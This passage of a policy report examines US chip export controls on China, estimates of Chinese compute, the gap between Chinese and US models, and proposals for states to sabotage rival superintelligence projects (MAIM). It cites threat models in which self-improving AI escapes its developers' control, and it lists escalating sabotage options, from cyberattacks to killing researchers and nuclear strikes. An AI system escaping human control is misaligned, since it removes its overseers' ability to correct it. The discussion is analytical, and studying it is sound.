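The Commerce Department said in July 2026 that exports of these chips had been minimal, and Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible even though more buyers had licences. Deliveries then increased, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

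China was also keeping the chips out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The 600,000 count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's accounts for that quarter, which would come to only $4,000 a chip, far below the normal price. If the count is right, most of those chips must have been left out of that quarter's sales.

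A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not buy at home. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China more compute than a threshold of about 750 H100s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

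In early December 2026, H200 sales to China were still legal with a licence, but Nvidia was no longer selling the chips there. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, had said the government would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was less than any of the largest American cloud companies owned. A different method, based on customs records and Chinese production, puts China's share of the compute installed since 2022 at about 10 per cent, as listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

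Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a median of 700,000. The two medians are reasonably close, but the detection rate is a guess, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

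China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings China's total to nearly 1.9 million, or a little over 8 per cent of the world's compute, which is close to the customs-based figure. Smuggling on that scale raised China's compute by more than half, so *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had good reason to conclude that smuggling significantly undermined the controls. Yet even the top of Epoch AI's range would give China only about an eighth of the world's compute.

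These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally permitted until November 2026. Much of this rental trade ran through South-East Asia. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that the United States has investigated for supplying Chinese customers, had imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than reporters could trace to its data centres. BIS put it on a trade blacklist in November. A Chinese developer that rented enough capacity could have had much more compute than China's share of chip ownership suggests.

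### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026, measured in compute, will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in petaflops | 2 | 13.5 |
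| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | up to 4 | 8 |

Even this output depends on foreign parts. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use imported HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

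Epoch AI also made a forecast for 2030 that is very favourable to China, in which the country's capacity to make HBM grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

These comparisons may understate Huawei's strength for some kinds of work. Its chips come closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a model than for training one. Huawei also compensates for slow chips by linking thousands of them together. However, its software is less mature, and nobody has published enough data to show how well its largest systems work. Huawei would still be behind even if the twenty-five-fold difference were a large overestimate.

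An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the 879,000 H200s that BIS approved would have roughly matched the table's figure for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

### The gap between released models

The gap between the two countries' models is far smaller than the gap in chips. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out a little over four months later. Chinese companies often release open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a gap of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks.

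A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both countries benefited equally from better algorithms, and their largest projects were in proportion to their total compute, the one with less would lag by

lag = 8 months × log₂(ratio of compute)

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that American compute could peak at seven times what Chinese companies have available. By the formula, a sevenfold difference would mean a lag of about 22 months, more than three times the measured lag.

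Part of the explanation is that copying a leading model takes fewer resources than developing one. A developer can train its model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how in this way or through informal conversations. CNAS describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to get around the controls. Distillation can keep them within a few months of the leaders, but this doesn't show that they could take the lead. A Chinese company could also put an unusually large share of its compute into one model.

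Release dates are also limited evidence because companies can keep their best models private, so the gap between released models partly reflects when companies choose to publish. Test scores don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with little compute could match a rival's model but be unable to serve as many users or run as many copies for research. Most importantly, nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. A four-month gap might mean the controls succeeded if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, or failed if they would have been a year behind anyway.

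### Bought time or faster self-sufficiency

The best evidence that the controls delayed China's AI development comes from the companies they affect. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory while China was catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips' memory bandwidth had grown by about 24 per cent a year since 2017, against 13 per cent elsewhere. Some of that progress had depended on the foreign memory that was then restricted.

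Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls handed the Chinese market to local competitors and hastened China's self-reliance. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. Developers who have no other choice could help Huawei improve by finding faults in its software and helping to fix them. Analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, also expected demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to domestic chips.

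If the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, the large investment decisions should have come after them. The main ones are these:

| Date | Chinese decision | American controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | First round of the state chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | Narrow limits only |
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025" plan, with a goal of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components by 2025 | Narrow limits only |
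| October 2019 | Second round, about 204 billion yuan | Limits on equipment; Huawei blacklisted |
| May 2024 | Third round, 344 billion yuan | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 |

China's push began eight years before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused it, though they may have intensified it. The fund's third round was slightly larger than the first two combined and brought its total to the nearly $100 billion that Egan cites. But the rounds came about five years apart, so another was due around 2024 anyway, and the AI boom gave China a reason to make it bigger. The dates don't show how much of the increase was a response to American policy.

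The extra money has not put China ahead of its old schedule either. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, aims for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. That goal is broader than the one in the 2015 plan, but its deadline is three years later.

The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese customers more than the government's. A Chinese AI company that could freely buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to settle for Huawei's. Selling China more chips now might not reverse the shift to domestic suppliers, because the Chinese government has restricted imports of the H20 and H200 to protect them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued on similar grounds that American sales would do little to limit the growth of Chinese chipmakers. It favoured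 tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which take longer to work but limit Chinese production for years.

Rhodium Group's forecasts show what the disagreement is worth. They give American compute as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, under two policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and sell compute to China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
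| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the ratio in 2030 would be five under either policy, so strict controls would give the United States no larger lead that year. They would still give it a much larger lead in 2027. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate either way, strict controls would leave the United States further ahead in both years. The controls could therefore both delay China and backfire, and their value depends on when a large lead matters most.

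### Slowing China without stopping it

The controls can delay China from reaching a dangerous capability, but they are poorly suited to preventing it. They limit the country's total supply of chips, and the Chinese government could give more of that supply to a single project. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed. If a capability required eight times the compute a Chinese project had, and algorithmic progress halved that requirement every eight months, the capability would be within the project's reach in two years without any new chips.

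Unlike the 2015 agreement with Iran, the export controls set no limits that China could accept in return for relief, and nothing China could do in its AI work would end them. Threats also tend to work better on states that have not yet started a program, as Miller found with nuclear sanctions, and China was already building advanced AI when the controls began.

A general delay could still be decisive if AI development reaches a point where a small lead becomes permanent. According to Rhodium Group, the American AI company Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls hold a similar view. They think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute. They also argue that the United States can slow its own work for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and others expect self-improvement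 to be another step in ordinary progress, in which case delaying China by a year would gain the United States about that much time.

Rhodium Group describes AI's contribution to building AI as a spectrum that began years ago with tasks such as writing code. If that is right, there may be no clear moment when a government could say that a rival was about to cross the threshold. Export controls apply all the time, so they don't depend on identifying that moment. To stop a particular project, the United States would have to find it, judge how close it was to the threshold and act against it directly.

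## Proposals to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would go beyond slowing a rival's AI industry and would sabotage any project it started to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

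Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and critics have attacked both. Nobody can measure its results the way inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges, so the case for it depends on arguments about what states would want and could do. An American company's release of a dangerous model in 2026 offers a partial test.

### How the threat is meant to work

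The argument for sabotage starts with fear of a rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons might eventually cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country a few months behind at the start could fall too far behind to catch up. The developer might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

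This is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. The leader could promise to use superintelligence peacefully, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist. A rival that believed this would want to act before the leader reached the threshold.

The second step is that rivals have the means to act. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as lax, and the chip supply chain as fragile enough for powerful states to block for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on research. They see an AI project as closer to Osirak, a single exposed building, than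 to Fordow, which is under a mountain. People disagree about how long destroying a data centre would delay the project.

States would start with espionage and escalate only as far as they had to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the steps that might follow, in rising order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody claims, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
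- frequent killings of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- small nuclear strikes on the same targets
- nuclear explosions high above the country, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks the later steps are much less likely than the early ones.

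In the last step, a state that expects to lose its project may decide not to race, or may choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. This is deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the attempt will fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call that action pre-emption, though strictly both it and MAIM are preventive.

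MAIM's supporters also want states to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other what would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate, and develop ways to verify what a rival's data centres were doing. They would build their own data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar logic in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each other.

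Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its project or a rival wrecks it, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and rivals have an 80 per cent chance of wrecking it. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while stopping is worth zero. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make racing worse than stopping. That threshold falls if the attack also destroys something the state already has, such as data centres used for ordinary business.

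Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even if a determined state raced anyway, because the state would have to divert resources into protecting itself and rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods. They add that a state that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. This last claim is doubtful, because MAIM would give even a state without such intentions good reason to fear sabotage and harden its data centres. Iran buried its nuclear sites for protection, and outsiders couldn't tell from that whether it meant to build a bomb.

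### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney distinguishes the forecast that states will sabotage superintelligence projects ("descriptive MAIM") from the recommendation that they do so ("normative MAIM"), and complains that critics have confused the two. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the sabotage would be a disaster. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage, though he thinks the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed. He breaks the forecast into three premises and gives each a probability.

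| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The first premise depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is too fast, China may not notice the danger in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a large enough lead to alarm its rivals. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would give China time to react. He mainly doubts that even superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. China can keep its nuclear command systems off the internet, and an attempt to disable its missiles might leave dozens of warheads it could still launch. James Fearon similarly argued in 2025 that states could take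 countermeasures that superintelligence would struggle to defeat, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

On the second premise, China has a strong motive to protect its sovereignty, and the United States could not be held to any promise once it had won. But China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. On the third, Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit its own AI work. But the United States might think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" were not followed by action, or it might move its AI work to underground or scattered data centres.

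Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, so Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The second and third figures are conditional, so they can be multiplied even if the premises influence one another. But all three are one researcher's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. It would be 39 per cent if each were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

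Delaney's figures also give probabilities for the ways MAIM could fail. There is a 30 per cent chance that China never becomes frightened enough, a 28 per cent chance that it does but fails to cause a six-month delay, and a 17 per cent chance that it attacks effectively but the United States refuses to back down. The United States would therefore defy two in five effective Chinese campaigns. Most of the danger comes from this last kind of failure, though it would not necessarily lead to a world war, because the two countries might still settle after a limited exchange.

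The estimate may miss the cases in which MAIM works best. If the threat alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would never have to attack, and the second premise, read literally, would be false. Miller identified the same problem in work on nuclear sanctions, because a threat that succeeds early leaves little to observe. Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as actions, but his second premise counts only actions.

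To decide whether anyone should encourage MAIM, he compares three futures: MAIM escalates into nuclear war, MAIM produces a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing while the United States races ahead alone. He values each of the last two by multiplying the chance of solving alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) by how good the world would be afterwards. Suppose someone thinks alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success in a race and 70 per cent after a slowdown. They value an American-led future at 100, one shared with China at 80, and nuclear war or failed alignment at zero. Racing is then worth 50 and a slowdown 56, so encouraging MAIM is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war, instead of the slowdown, is below about 11 per cent.

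The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree on the facts want opposite policies. People who prefer MAIM might leave data centres less secure against foreign spies and try to make Chinese leaders worry more about superintelligence, while people who prefer an American race would protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Delaney recommends research on alignment and on verifying agreements whichever side is right.

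### Where to draw the line

A threat of sabotage works best if the developer knows what would provoke it. Delaney doubts that AI development includes any event as distinct as a nuclear attack. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase gave China a reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified in an intelligence recursion, where a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. They distinguish this from AI that merely helps human researchers. But the shift from one to the other may be gradual, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from superintelligence, argued that a recursion might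 take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond once it began. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

Setting an earlier threshold for sabotage would allow more time to act but would also affect more harmless work. Bombing a civilian nuclear programme raises the same problem, because the programme might never have produced a weapon.

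Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would get a jet shot down, but the possibility makes it more careful.

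In both examples the forbidden act is at least recognisable, as a pilot knows when he is flying towards a border. A company that enlarges a training run may believe it is doing ordinary business, and a vague line is a bigger problem when the developer doesn't know it is near one.

If talking fails, Hendrycks and Khoja would use early attacks to warn the developer that it has gone too far. This conflicts with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. The attackers who damaged Iran's centrifuges wanted engineers to blame their own machines, and a developer that did so wouldn't know it had been warned. If it recognises sabotage but can't identify the saboteur, it knows that someone objects but not whom to negotiate with. States could claim responsibility, but that would invite retaliation.

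### Observing a rival's progress

To sabotage a rival's project in time, a state has to know how close the project is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) identifies four obstacles. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much and are easier to hide. Progress may come in sudden jumps, too fast for spies and diplomats to keep up. Many laboratories work on advanced AI, often at several sites, which makes them harder to monitor. Spying is also itself provocative, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress also help a state copy it.

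Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, cites the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them. The surprise did not require China to hide a project, since a private company published the model for anyone to download.

A state can overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. In another, it overlooks a new model design and China wins the race. He expects governments to fear the second error more, so a nervous state may attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, may attack first.

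Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if genuine bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a genuine bid, and spies flag 80 per cent of the genuine bids and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 genuine bids and 95 harmless projects. More than two-thirds of the attacks based on these warnings would hit harmless projects.

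Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states would misjudge one another even without a theory of deterrence, and that MAIM at least includes measures to reduce the confusion, such as inspecting data centres and verifying where chips are. This is a fair reply to critics who assume that states would be calm without MAIM. But Arnold's objection is about timing, because states would need those measures before the dangerous period began. Some of the tools that MAIM's supporters rely on don't exist yet, and until they do, governments would be acting on roughly the same intelligence that failed to predict R1.

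OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a limited test of what rivals can learn. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach Critical, the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations but restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

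No government is publicly known to have tried to stop the release, though any covert attempt might have stayed secret. OpenAI itself slowed down for a while and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Foreign governments had 27 days between the first warning and the release, but only two after OpenAI confirmed the result. Both the warning and the confirmation came from OpenAI's own announcements, which a developer that expected sabotage would have had good reason not to make. By 1 September the model was finished, and wrecking the data centre that trained it would not have destroyed copies stored elsewhere. To stop Astra, a state would have had to attack in August or earlier, while OpenAI was still uncertain.

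The episode weakens the idea that a dangerous threshold would be obvious in time to act. A company defined the threshold and announced the result, but its warning was still too uncertain to justify an attack until almost the day of release. The episode doesn't show that states would tolerate a bid for superintelligence, because a model can be very good at breaking into computers without giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals may have seen Astra as one more advance in a crowded field.

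### Attacking a nuclear-armed rival

Israel and the United States attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, whereas the two leading AI powers both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so an attack on it may seem more aggressive than intended. For example, a strike meant only to slow one project could look like the start of a larger war.

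MAIM's supporters rely on gradual escalation to control this danger. China would begin with a cyberattack or by cutting a cable, giving both sides time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. These steps would also show that China was serious, which speeches might not do.

Starting with mild measures works only if they achieve something. Stuxnet set Iran back only briefly, and Iran improved its security afterwards. If the first cyberattacks on an AI project failed in the same way, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and escalating against a developer that now expected an attack. Mild measures are the safest, but they may be too weak to stop a state that thinks it is about to win.

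Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. An outright attack would thus be most likely when the evidence was strongest and the least time remained. Leaders may hold back even then, as the United States did in 1964, when it knew that China was about to test a bomb and chose not to attack. But American officials had decided that they could deter a nuclear China, and their successors might not believe that they could deter a China with superintelligence.

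Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race would create a danger of war with or without sabotage. They suggest that a country like Russia, with weak AI of its own, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. On this view, the option of sabotage makes war less likely by giving frightened states an alternative. But it could also make war more likely by encouraging attacks those states would not otherwise attempt. The nuclear record doesn't show which effect is larger, because none of its sabotage campaigns targeted a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

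### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

These proposals depend on leaders taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction because nobody has seen it. Such leaders, they argue, are less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to guard against AI that escapes human control. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not anticipate superintelligence in time to threaten to stop it.

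Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin even if national leaders don't yet believe the arguments about superintelligence. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology, and military cyber units prepare attacks on it. Many American security analysts already know the arguments, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it safer to assume that Chinese analysts do too. Attitudes can also change quickly. The idea of keeping the peace by threatening mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

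Routine preparation makes an attack possible, but a leader still has to order it. A state might spend years with a cyber unit able to disable a data centre but no leader who thought the danger justified the risk. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear weapon would be intolerable, and the United States still didn't bomb China. Leaders' doubts therefore seriously weaken the forecast that MAIM will happen. They weaken the recommendation less, because its supporters could try to convince leaders of the danger, although success would make leaders readier to attack as well as quicker to negotiate.

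### The CNAS report and China's reaction

*Superpowers and AGI*, written by former White House official Jacob Stokes and published by the American think tank CNAS on 27 August 2026, brought the subject to a wider public. The report assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists or is imminent. AGI usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. One of the report's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how to try to keep China from building AGI. The report also recommends setting up diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

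The report lists military strikes as the last of several options for a state that has fallen behind, which is different from recommending them. The press nonetheless made the report sound like a call for war. TechRadar's headline was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and Wilkins (2026) had a milder one, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, Stokes calls strikes "the most dangerous" option, with "the most escalation risk", and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

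Stokes went somewhat further at an online event in early September. He said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. The options he discussed ran from diplomacy to strikes on data centres, and he acknowledged that such options could lead to full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI.

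Chinese commentators treated the strikes as a real proposal. An opinion piece in the state-run Global Times described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warned that the report's ideas could enter official policy because people move easily between CNAS and the government. Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. In 蕃新聞's account, he wanted China to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal and said such threats were meant to prevent a war.

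Hu no longer runs the newspaper, and neither he nor an opinion piece can commit the Chinese government. But he responded as MAIM's critics predicted, answering a threat of limited sabotage with a threat of unlimited retaliation. His response also shows that the careful wording of a recommendation may matter little once a rival's press has reported it.

The report's analysis weakens the case for intervening. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. It adds that AGI is the central goal in Silicon Valley but not among China's AI researchers, and that its arrival may be neither a single event nor observable. If so, participants in an honest exercise might conclude that there is no good moment to strike, which would be useful to learn before a crisis.

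### Force authorised by a treaty

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and his RAND colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and say its rivals could even consider the attempt an act of war. Existing law gives their argument little support. After its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel also argued that a dangerous capability justified an early attack, and the Security Council unanimously rejected that argument.

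Researchers at MIRI have tried to give such action a legal basis. Their 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing power that anyone could use to train AI. Members would track chips to check compliance, and would ban research that brought superintelligence closer. If a state broke the limits, the treaty would authorise "protective actions", which could include cyber sabotage and the destruction of AI hardware by force.

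A common limit on computing power, checked by inspectors, would remedy several of MAIM's weaknesses. A numerical limit is a clearer line than an intelligence recursion, and inspectors would supply better evidence than spies. The enforcers would also have accepted the limit themselves. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and a common limit would remove that grievance.

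However, a treaty can't give its members rights over countries that never joined it. States' obligations under the UN Charter override their other agreements, so an agreement between the United States and China could not make it legal to bomb a data centre in a third country. They could ask the Security Council to authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto this. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a precedent either, because a state that breaks its safeguards does not become a lawful target.

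Legal permission to use force would matter least in the most dangerous case, in which China or the United States secretly broke the limits. The treaty would support the other country's response, but that country would still face a nuclear-armed opponent. Force would be more practical against a smaller country that sheltered a hidden project, especially if both great powers agreed to act. In 1963, the United States wanted that kind of cooperation from the Soviet Union against China but didn't get it.

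MIRI's researchers would start with an agreement and use force to protect it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to come first and make states willing to accept inspections and eventually a treaty. Their approach can begin without anyone's consent, whereas MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. But until states reached an agreement, they would be threatening one another over a threshold that they had not agreed on and might not be able to detect.

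## How long attacks on computing capacity would delay an AI project

Destroying a country's chips and data centres might delay its most advanced AI project by one to five years. That rough estimate comes from a quantitative model built by a researcher whom Delaney mentored. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed MAIM, predicts that quieter sabotage will make strikes on data centres unnecessary. The researcher examined what such strikes would achieve if states launched them anyway, and concluded that they could slow a determined rival but not hold it back indefinitely.

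### How the model measures delay

The model compares two futures for a country's AI project. In the first, nobody attacks and the country's compute grows as forecast. In the second, an attack removes some of that compute on a chosen date. The delay is how much later the project reaches a given capability in the second future than in the first.

The researcher measures that capability in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for algorithm quality. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the chips, effective compute doubles. The two targets, superintelligence and an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

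The model takes Romeo Dean's forecast of worldwide growth in physical compute and divides the total between countries. China's share falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the researcher expects the United States to block some of China's chip imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the share China owned at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

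The estimate of software progress comes from an AI Futures Project model in which researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. An attack therefore slows the search for better algorithms as well as leaving fewer chips for training. But the project keeps every improvement it has already found.

### Why a 90 per cent loss is soon made up

In the model, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing compute delays an AI project very little. The country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, so most of the chips that matter for a future system haven't been made when the attack happens.

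Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, doubles its total every year, and loses 90 units in an attack. Over the next year it adds the 100 units it had planned to add, which gives it 110 instead of 200. After two years it has 310 instead of 400, and after three it has 710 instead of 800. The shortfall is still 90 units, but that is only 11 per cent of what the country would have had.

If growth is smooth, the delay in reaching the total that the country would otherwise have had after t years is

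delay = log₂(1 + 0.9 ÷ 2ᵗ) years

This comes to 11 months when t is zero and to three and a half months when t is two.

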